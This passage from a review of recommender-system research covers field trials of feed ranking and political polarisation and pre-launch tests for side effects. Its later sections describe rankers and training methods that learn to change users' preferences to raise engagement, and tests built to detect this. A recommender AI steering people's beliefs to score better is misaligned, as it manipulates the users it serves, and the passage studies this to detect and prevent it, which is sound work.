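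The researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a random share of 23,377 people, from late September to late December. These posts made up 36.2% of what those people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the replacements came from politically neutral sources, so people saw only slightly more from the other side. They also saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, changed detectably.

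Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not smaller ones. If ratings of the two parties varied as much as they did in a later trial, the researchers could have missed a change of up to 4 points in the gap between those ratings.

The change to people's political reading was also modest. Political posts made up only about 7% of the median user's feed, and a little over half of those came from like-minded sources. Cutting those like-minded posts by a third removes about 13 of every thousand posts in the feed.

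### The emergency changes

Critics later objected that Facebook's ranker had changed during the study. Around the election, Meta introduced temporary emergency measures to limit false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued that these measures had reduced misinformation in the control group's ranked feeds. Readers of the chronological-feed study might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranker protects people from misinformation.

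Suppose that, per thousand posts, a chronological feed shows 10 untrustworthy ones, the usual ranker shows 12 and the emergency version shows 8. A trial during the emergency would show that ranking reduces such posts, even though the usual ranker increases them.

Despite this objection, the trial still measured the effect of replacing the ranker Facebook was running that autumn, because users were assigned at random. But the null result on attitudes is weaker evidence about the usual ranker, since people who gave up an unusually cautious feed may have had less to gain.

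The commentary *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023) says the null results "expose the limits" of trying to depolarise people by changing the feed. The Niskanen Center went further, suggesting that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization." The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because removing a cause does not always undo its effects, and nearly everyone in these trials had been using a ranked feed for years.

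### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching from X's chronological feed to its ranked feed, and of switching the other way. In 2023 X let users choose between the two. The researchers recruited active American users that July and paid them to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last.

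Before the trial, 3,759 participants had used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers compared participants only with others who had started on the same feed. Effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number in the middle four rows means a more conservative view.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
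| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Objection to the criminal investigations of Donald Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on made people's views more conservative. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The 95% confidence interval for the combined index runs from 0.04 to 0.21. This is roughly the range of effects that fit the data, so the true effect could be as small as a third of the estimate or nearly twice as large. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change.

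Turning the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. A small sample doesn't fully explain this, because that comparison had three times as many participants, and a reversal of 0.12 would have been easy to detect.

### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's ranked feed showed about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but those who switched away from it did not unfollow the accounts they were already following.

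Suppose someone follows ten accounts that each post once a day, and one belongs to an activist. That activist's posts make up 10% of their chronological feed. The ranker then recommends five more activists, and the person follows them all. If the person now turns the ranker off, six of the fifteen daily posts, or 40%, still come from activists, because the chronological feed includes the accounts the ranker recommended.

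The researchers found signs of this in real feeds. At the end of the trial, their browser extension also collected the chronological feeds of some participants who were using the ranked feed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts in it from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the ranked feed than for those who had never switched. This figure comes from a much smaller group, since only 599 participants ran the extension at the end.

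The explanation is plausible but not proven. The asymmetry comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds, not from surveying the same people after seven weeks with the algorithm on and again after turning it off. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but these users may also have differed in ways the survey missed, such as wanting more control over what they see.

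Dropout is a smaller concern. People asked to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who could keep their current feed (22.7% against 20.9%), and the main results held when the researchers accounted for selective dropout. About 85% of those who remained in the study said they had used their assigned feed all or most of the time.

This trial affects how to interpret the Meta results. Participants in the chronological-feed study kept the friends, pages and groups they had added while Facebook's ranker was making suggestions. If the ranker had already influenced their opinions through those sources, three months without the ranker might have made no difference. The null result therefore shows that removing the ranker did not quickly change people's views, but it leaves open whether the ranker had changed them earlier.

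The argument holds for opinions on policy and the news, but Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction. Their trial therefore gives no reason to think that Facebook's ranker had already made people dislike the other party and that the Meta trials came too late to detect it. The trial also covered only X, during one summer, under an owner with strong political views, and X's ranker promoted conservative posts to users of both parties. A ranker that promoted each side's posts to its own supporters might push the two sides apart instead of moving both in the same direction.

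### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once. It removes some angry posts, adds some untrustworthy ones and makes the platform duller. Moving only the hostile posts within the feed tests more directly whether they affect people.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested feed reranking with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Political posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of what participants saw.

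The trial lasted ten days, and feeds changed only in the last seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team had not removed any posts, partly to avoid concerns about censorship.

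The day after the trial, participants rated their warmth towards the other party's supporters out of 100. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more gave ratings 2.5 points colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the size of each effect is very uncertain, but the two experiments support each other because reducing and increasing hostile posts moved ratings in opposite directions.

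The two experiments had effects of about the same size, although the first cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. The similarity could be chance, given the wide intervals. Alternatively, a few hostile posts may be enough to affect people, or attacks from the reader's own side may be especially persuasive.

In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts also rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100, and people shown more rated it about 5 points higher. These effects on mood were no longer detectable by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues did not follow people after that, so the change in warmth may have faded too.

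About a quarter of the 1,662 people who qualified did not complete the study, and dropout rates were similar in the treatment and control groups. Three quarters of those who finished said they had noticed no effect on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This is the best evidence so far that hostile posts in a real feed change how people feel about the other party. It doesn't show that ranking for engagement puts those posts in the feed. Hostile posts in this trial got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts got more than non-political ones. Evidence that ranking does add hostile posts comes from Milli and colleagues, who compared Twitter's two feeds and found more hostility in the ranked one, but they studied an earlier version of the ranker.

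### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested whether a ranker designed to reduce hostility would have a lasting effect. The team invited researchers to propose new ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two of its own. A browser extension applied the five rankers to participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 were in a control group and the rest were each assigned one of the rankers.

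The table gives the estimated effect of each ranker. The polarisation index, in standard deviations, combines participants' ratings of both parties with how comfortable they would be having friends from each. Before the changes, participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook and 3 on X in the browser the team tracked.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
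|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
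| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.003 to 0.05. Only Add News and the ranker that demoted toxic posts had significant effects individually, and the trial was too small to show that they were better than the others. The gap between ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, a change that is not quite significant on its own at the 5% level.

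The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and most did not change, including wellbeing, knowledge of the news and support for political violence. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The result on polarisation is more credible than that suggests because all five estimates are in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect.

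People were also slightly less positive about their experience of the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations). Most of this decline came from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers, one of which was also among the two that most clearly reduced polarisation.

The paper reports that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These figures need some caution because the paper presents them as the average for all five rankers, but they are almost identical to its figures for the two bridging rankers alone. A simple average of all five gives a rise on X of only 0.13 minutes. Four of the five estimates for X were still positive, so a less hostile ranker clearly need not reduce a platform's use much. The Diverse Approval ranker, however, cut time on X by about a sixth.

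### Who was left at the end

More than 17,000 people installed the extension for this trial, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the last survey in January 2025. Dropout this large can bias a trial if the treatment causes some of it. For example, if an irritating ranker made the angriest users leave, the remaining users would be calmer on average even if nobody had changed.

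The design protects against part of this problem. The extension left every feed in its original order for at least the first two weeks, so people who removed it in the first week could not have been reacting to a new ranker. After that, the treatment and control groups answered the surveys at similar rates.

Equal dropout makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the sample representative. The team had to contact over 250,000 people to find its participants, 62% of whom were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

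The six-month figure also overstates how long people had the new feeds when researchers last measured their attitudes. The two bridging rankers began in early September and the others in October, and three of them did not reach Facebook until 21 October. By the January survey, people had used them for about three to four months. The extension did not work on phones, so many participants probably saw their ordinary feeds for much of the day.

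### Hiding toxic posts and adding news

Removing hostility can also have drawbacks. In an earlier field trial, an extension that hid toxic posts reduced people's use of social media. A new trial by some of the same researchers, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), measured how people felt. For six weeks, an extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that a classifier scored as toxic. The 664 participants were all desktop users. Some took part during the 2024 election campaign and others outside it.

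Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25), and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Some control participants had the same proportion of posts hidden at random, and their symptoms did not change, so missing posts alone do not explain the result. Loneliness also rose, and the effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that hiding a friend's angry post also hides what the friend is thinking about.

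This was a small trial, and its result is hard to reconcile with that of the much larger Ranking Challenge, where demoting toxic posts had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The results may differ because demoted posts, unlike hidden ones, remain in the feed. The two trials also used different questions, and the Ranking Challenge question was about cheerfulness and energy, not symptoms. Either way, a firm that removes hostile posts to reduce polarisation should check what else people lose.

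In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed the information YouTube's recommender had about users instead of its rules. They recruited 2,142 frequent users for a month. After a week of observation, an extension played videos from reliable and balanced news channels in a hidden browser tab for some of them. It did this for two weeks so that YouTube would register an interest in news. Other users saw a banner about the benefits of following the news.

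The hidden videos led YouTube to recommend more news, and people watched more of it, even after the extension had stopped. Recommendations also became less tilted towards the user's own side, especially for conservatives. Time spent on YouTube did not fall. The banner had no detectable effect. Because the researchers altered viewing histories at random, the effects of the hidden videos are strong evidence for the part of the feedback loop in which viewing history shapes both recommendations and later viewing.

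Yu and colleagues detected no change in attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in true and false claims. This may not conflict with the Ranking Challenge, where adding news reduced polarisation, because their study may have been too small to detect an effect of that size. If they divided people about equally among their three groups, each had around 700 members, and a simple comparison of two such groups would usually miss an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations. The effect of Add News in the Ranking Challenge was less than a third of that.

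### Why the results differ

| Trial | Change to the feed | People | Time with the new feed | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram | About 44,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less from like-minded sources on Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranker turned on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | None detected |
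| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranker turned off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts on X moved down | 727 | 7 days | Other party rated 2.1 points warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts on X added | 529 | 7 days | Other party rated 2.5 points colder |
| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | Five new rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit | 9,386 | 3 to 4 months before the last survey | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller |
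| Yu and colleagues | More news on YouTube | 2,142 | 2 weeks | None detected |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when effect sizes are compared. The Meta trial on like-minded sources ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is consistent with the effect of 0.027 found in the Ranking Challenge. No trial in the table found that changing the feed shifted feelings about the parties by more than a few points out of 100.

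The content that changed also matters. In the first four rows, researchers changed the order of posts or the politics of their sources, and the amount of hostile content changed only as a by-product. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly and found an effect within a week. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives this as the most likely reason its results differ from Meta's. A calm post from a political opponent and an insulting one both count as exposure to the other side, but they probably affect the reader differently.

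Changing a feed affects some attitudes and emotions more than others. Most people have held their feelings about the two main parties for years, while their view of a new criminal investigation or a foreign leader may depend on what they read last month. Turning on X's ranker changed views of the second kind but not feelings about the parties. Anger in the moment changed most easily and faded fastest, at least in Piccardi's trial.

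X is also more political than Facebook. About a third of the posts that Piccardi's participants saw were political, although the study excluded people who saw very few political posts. For the median Facebook user, the figure was 7%. The same rule for demoting hostile posts will therefore change much more of a typical feed on X than on Facebook.

Effects were not larger in longer trials. The largest shift in feelings came from the shortest trial, in which researchers asked their question the day after treatment. But the longer trials also changed different things, so this comparison doesn't show that effects shrink with time. To test that, researchers would have to give the same feed to some people for a week and to others for six months. The Ranking Challenge does make it less likely that the whole effect is a novelty that wears off within weeks.

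Most of these trials removed something that might be harmful or added something that might help. Nyhan and colleagues say they chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it partly for ethical reasons. That caution is sensible, but it means few trials test the original worry that a ranker adds harmful content and people get worse. The main exceptions are Piccardi's second experiment and the part of the X study covering the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed. Both found effects.

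Field experiments provide fairly good evidence that a ranker which demotes hostility could make people dislike the other party slightly less. The evidence that existing rankers have increased this dislike is weaker, because the trials that compared a platform's own ranker with a chronological feed found no effect on affective polarisation.

### One changed feed in an unchanged society

Each of these trials changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. Participants' friends still had their old feeds and kept sharing what they saw there. The treatment can also affect people in the control group, a problem called interference.

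The experiments also gave people who write posts no reason to change what they wrote. Poland's parties wrote more negative posts after Facebook changed the ranking for everyone, but no party would rewrite its posts for the 1,400 or so people who had one of the Ranking Challenge's rankers. If ranking for engagement mainly makes politicians and journalists angrier, both the treatment and control groups read the angrier material, so comparing them doesn't measure that effect. The comparison also misses any effect of ranking on elections or television news, because both groups are exposed to those too.

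The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects its rankers to have larger effects if a platform adopts them, because the change would reach phones, less hostile users would share less hostile material, and people who write posts would have a reason to be more constructive. All three mechanisms are plausible, but the trial tested none of them. People who write posts could also learn to imitate whatever the new ranker rewards, as the reply girls did, and a post that a classifier rates as compassionate might then be as manipulative as the ones it replaced.

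A trial that starts today also cannot show what society would have been like if ranked feeds had never existed. Participants' opinions, the accounts they follow and their political parties have already had years to adapt to ranking. To get closer to the effect on a whole society, a platform would have to change the ranker for entire towns or countries, leave it unchanged in others, and track both groups long enough for authors and institutions to respond.

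## Tests before launch that need no live users

A field experiment has to expose people to a new ranker to measure its effects on them. Before running one, a firm can look for some side effects with four kinds of test that need no live users.

| Test | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive diagram | The ranker's design and assumptions about cause and effect | Whether the ranker could score better by changing its users |
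| Unit test | A training method | Whether that method produces rankers that exploit such an opportunity |
| Learned user model | Logs of what people saw and chose | A forecast of preference shifts under a new ranker |
| Offline replay | Stored lists of candidate items | What a new ranker would have put at the top |

### Incentive diagrams

An incentive diagram shows what a system can influence and what raises its score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, explain how to draw one, with an arrow from each cause to each effect. In their recommender example, the system chooses posts to get clicks, and the posts affect clicks in two ways:

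posts → clicks

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

The system can have an incentive to control a quantity only if a chain of arrows in the causal diagram runs from its decision, through that quantity, to its score. The user's later opinions lie on such a chain, but their original opinions don't because the system can't change them, even though they affect clicks.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the incentive can't exist without such a chain, whatever the numbers. If there is a chain, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers. In the earlier example of a cooking channel and a political talk show, changing the user is worthwhile over 20 steps but not over four, even though the arrows are the same in both cases. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive at the design stage without any data, but it can't measure one.

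Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive in their example by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model of the user's original preferences would make the predictions, so changing the user's preferences would no longer raise the score.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) showed that the diagram of this design has two readings, one safe and one not. Suppose someone clicks on 10% of political videos offered one at a time, but on 30% after watching several in a row. A prediction model trained on logs of many such runs might learn the 30% figure, and the ranker would then be rewarded for the change in the user after all. Everitt and colleagues had warned about this and suggested training the model to predict clicks on posts offered individually. But the diagram would look the same either way, so an engineer who checked only its arrows would miss the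 difference. According to *Discovering Agents*, engineers can trust such a diagram only if the rule that produces each quantity doesn't depend on the other rules. Here, the rule for predicting clicks depends on how people react to recommendations.

### Removing the reward for changing users

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned the diagrams into a training method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to decide which beliefs deserve points. Their method avoids that decision by ignoring any reward that the system gains through the delicate part:

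score of a choice = the reward it would earn if the user's preferences had developed as they would under a default choice

In the talk show example, if the default is that preferences stay as they are, every showing of the talk show counts for only 0.4 points, so the ranker ranks it below the cooking channel, which counts for 0.5.

The ranker can still respond to changes in the user's interests that it has no incentive to cause. If a friend gets the user interested in the talk show and it starts to earn 0.6, the ranker will show it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The robot won't push someone into a river to clear a shortcut, but it will take the shortcut if the person has already fallen in.

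Farquhar and colleagues tried three defaults in the simulated news site that Krueger's team built: the preferences readers would have developed under random recommendations, a simple rule for how preferences drift, and the readers' starting preferences. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. All three slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

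None of them stopped the drift. The simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. An accurate ranker changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people hear arguments from many directions. But they also describe a case where the content someone finds most interesting would radicalise them, and a ranker would show it even with no incentive to radicalise anyone.

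The method also can't prevent a cascade that needs no change in anyone's preferences. In the earlier example of 100 users, everyone's preferences stayed the same, so holding them at their default would leave every score unchanged.

The default is also hard to estimate. Beyond a single step, no experiment on real people can measure the quantity the method needs, because nobody can observe a person reacting to one feed with the preferences they would have developed under another. Engineers have to calculate it in a simulation, and the result depends on how well the simulation represents people.

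### Unit tests for training methods

Krueger and colleagues designed two unit tests for training methods, like those programmers use to check one small part of a program at a time. In each test, a learner can do well either in the intended way or by changing its own future inputs, and it fails if it adopts the second approach.

In the first test, the learner guesses two random numbers, A and B, in every round. Both average zero, and the penalty is the squared error, so the best guess for each is zero. However, if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for B, A will be zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both gives an average penalty of 2 per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for B raises the average penalty on B to about 1.25, but removes the penalty on A from the second round onward, so the total falls to about 1.25. The high guess for B is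 like a recommendation that does badly now but makes the user easier to predict later.

The second test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
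| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and lowers the reward in the next round by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the learner to optimise only the current round, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it fails the test, because later rewards have influenced it.

Ordinary training passed both tests. It adjusts the learner using only the current round's result, so a benefit that arrives a round later almost never affects what the learner does.

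Population-based training, the method from the simulated news site that periodically replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, often failed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a habitual cooperator scores 0 in the round used for the comparison and a habitual defector scores −0.5, so the method copies the cooperator. The reward for each move hasn't changed, but the method has selected learners that benefit from their own earlier moves. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain a cooperator by chance, and when the method compared learners more often.

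One myopic learner failed without any selection. It used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each move, and made a random move 10% of the time. In three of five runs it kept cooperating in 80% to 90% of rounds. Because it tended to repeat its last move, cooperation mostly followed cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection mostly followed defection, for a reward of −0.5, so cooperating looked about as good as defecting.

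A firm would therefore need to test the whole process that produces its ranker, including any step that chooses between versions, such as the trials of changes proposed by YouTube's language-model agents.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A cooperator that moves into a copy just left by a defector earns −1, while the defector that takes the cooperator's place earns 0.5, so selection favours defectors. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. However, with ten learners and a comparison after every round, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

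Swapping did not work well in the simulated news site, and Farquhar and colleagues give two reasons. Each ranker eventually returned to readers it had already influenced, so swapping weakened the incentive without removing it. The groups of readers also became less alike as the rankers changed them, so a ranker could no longer fairly compare its new group with its old one. In their own run, swapping slowed learning and drift at first, but the varied readers eventually made the rankers more accurate, which caused more drift.

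A failed unit test is therefore more informative than a pass. Population-based training failed the tests and also increased drift on the news site, whereas context swapping passed the tests but didn't help there. Neither test contains information about real users, so a firm would need other evidence to learn whether its audience can change in ways a ranker might exploit.

### Forecasting preference shifts from logs

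Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose getting that evidence from a platform's logs. These contain the lists people saw and the items they chose, but not their preferences. The researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, then train a neural network to infer the preferences that best explain each person's next choice.

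The trained model can simulate how people would respond to a ranker that nobody has used yet. The model estimates a person's current preferences, the new ranker produces a list, and the model predicts which item the person would choose. The simulation then adds that choice to the person's history and repeats. Running it many times for many people gives a forecast of how preferences would change.

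The next step is to decide whether the movement is a problem. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define bad shifts. They list a few "safe shifts" that they trust reasonably well and measure how far the forecast departs from them:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item chosen at step t under the new ranker, uₜ is the person's preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have had after a safe shift. Each is a list of numbers. The dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, which gives the item's value to the person. E is an average over possible outcomes, and Σ adds up the steps.

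Suppose a new ranker leads someone to choose ten political videos, each worth 0.9 to them when they choose it. If the same videos would have been worth only 0.4 to them after a safe shift, D is 10 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5. A large D means people enjoy their feeds only because the ranker has changed their preferences. The formula has a flaw, because the differences can be negative. If a ranker left someone bored by videos they would otherwise have loved, D would fall, even though their preferences had changed just as much.

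Carroll and colleagues use two kinds of safe shift. One is no shift from the initial preferences. The other is the shift that would happen under random recommendations, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They designed these users to become more predictable, and so easier to engage, when their preferences were in certain regions. The table shows engagement under each ranker, followed by the value of the same choices under the two safe sets of preferences. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

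| Ranker | Engagement | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, penalised for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon ranker's total score was 35% worse than the myopic ranker's, which was 40% worse than the penalised ranker's. The long-horizon ranker pushed users' preferences into a single region, and the myopic ranker did the same to a lesser degree.

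The penalised ranker's win is unsurprising, since the researchers trained it to maximise the same total. It also got 30% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon ranker, which a firm might find hard to accept. Comparing the two unpenalised rankers is more informative. The long-horizon one had the highest engagement and the lowest total, so a firm that looked only at engagement would have launched the ranker that changed people most.

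Those scores used the simulated users' true preferences. A real firm would have only the learned model, so Carroll and colleagues also trained and scored rankers with that model. It still scored the penalised ranker well ahead, and its estimate of 15.15 was close to the true total of 15.52. But it overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon ranker, the one that most needed catching, giving it 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A ranker that pushes people into unfamiliar territory may produce histories unlike any in the logs, where a learned model has the least data to draw on.

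Real people are harder to model because their preferences depend on their beliefs about the world. Carroll and colleagues expect that capturing this would take much larger and more varied datasets. The method also forecasts each person separately, so it would miss a cascade unless engineers added a model of how users affect one another.

### Who decides which changes are safe

Using Carroll and colleagues' two baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Someone who starts using YouTube with no interest in politics and becomes a well-informed voter has moved a long way from their starting preferences. A ranker that helped them do this looks suspect if it is judged by those preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude" and say they don't want a system that actively keeps people as they are. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish between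 giving a system no incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to stop them changing. They often prefer the first, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

Random recommendations allow for change but aren't neutral either. They reflect the catalogue, which creators may have filled with material that suited the old ranker. If half of all political videos are angry because the old ranker promoted angry videos, a random feed of political videos will be half angry too, and the method will treat that feed's effects as natural.

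A firm that chooses its own baseline can choose one that makes its ranker look harmless. Publishing the forecast shifts under several baselines would make this harder, and regulators or panels of users could help choose them. Path-specific objectives raise the same problem, because someone has to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this "a complicated ethical decision". Their own choice to protect readers' interests but not their loyalty is open to dispute, because a site can lose its moderate readers without changing anyone's interests.

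### Replaying stored recommendations

In offline replay, engineers take lists of candidates that a real system produced, have a new ranker reorder them, and compare the results. This needs no theory of how people change. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* to find out what would happen if language models ranked political videos on YouTube.

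Ghasemian and colleagues started with viewing histories from the earlier study with counterfactual bots, which had recorded up to 30 sidebar suggestions after each video. They cut the histories into overlapping sessions of ten videos and kept the 9,848 sessions, from 97 people, with enough political or social content. Three language models then reordered the suggestions using short summaries of the videos. In one prompt, the researchers asked only for a good match with what the person had been watching. In the other, they also asked for a broader range of topics and viewpoints, and told the model to demote conspiratorial or extreme videos.

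The table shows the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video chosen at random, in sessions where the person had been watching right-leaning material. YouTube's own order scored 0.48, where 0.50 means no tendency either way.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the person's viewing | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Also broaden the range and demote such videos | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

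With the first prompt, two of the models raised the share of such videos in the top five from 20% to 35%, with higher positions given more weight. The increase came mainly among people who had already watched such material. The third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not raise the share significantly. It also refused nearly all requests for partisan rankings in a separate test, so built-in safeguards may also have affected its response to the first prompt. A firm that switched language models could therefore get a very different feed with the same prompt.

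The second prompt lost most of the first prompt's gain in relevance, but its rankings still matched people's viewing at least as well as YouTube's did. YouTube doesn't rank for similarity alone, so this doesn't show that people would have liked the new order as much as YouTube's.

The labels are a weak point. GPT-4o-mini flagged videos as conspiratorial or extreme, but when researchers checked a sample of 300 videos, human annotators agreed with only 62% of its flags and agreed only moderately with one another. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the three rankers, so in that case it both demoted the videos and counted them. The other two rankers produced larger reductions, which suggests that this overlap doesn't explain the result.

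Replay can't show how users would respond to a new ranking, because a log records reactions only to what people saw at the time. If the new ranker moves a calm documentary to the top, there is no way to tell from the log whether the person would have watched it, ignored it or closed the page. In this study, the next video the person watched was among the 30 stored suggestions in only 1.1% of sessions, so the researchers had to check whether each ranker promoted the suggestion most similar to that video.

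A replay tests whether a new objective changes exposure at one step. If the person had chosen differently, the suggestions that followed would also have changed, but a replay keeps returning to the path the person took under the old ranker. It therefore can't measure the effects on users, authors or the next round of data.

### Simulated societies

To study reactions without live users, researchers have to simulate them. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) offers a framework for comparing recommenders in simulation. A model needs an environment, users who see only part of it, and a recommender that sees more. It also needs separate measures of success for the recommender, the users and society, so that researchers don't mistake a rise in engagement for a benefit to everyone.

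Carvalho's example is a network of people who play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. They copy neighbours who do well, and they ask the recommender for a new contact when a neighbour defects. Engagement is the number of requests, and the social measure is the share of people who cooperate at the end. The two conflict because contented people stop asking for new contacts. Recommending defectors produced the most requests, while recommending cooperators produced the most cooperation.

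Recommenders trained to maximise requests generally left few cooperators, though in a network of 30 people about half still cooperated. Matching cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors did worse than random matching. Carvalho suspects this segregation left defectors with fewer cooperators to learn from, but did not test this.

Carvalho then let simulated users switch recommenders by copying better-off neighbours. A recommender that suggested cooperators grew from 10% of users to just over half, drawing them from one that stood in for an engagement maximiser. This is weak evidence for competition as a remedy, because the stand-in recommended people at random. Users in the model could also see which neighbours were doing well, which is much harder to judge on a real platform.

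### How well simulated users match real ones

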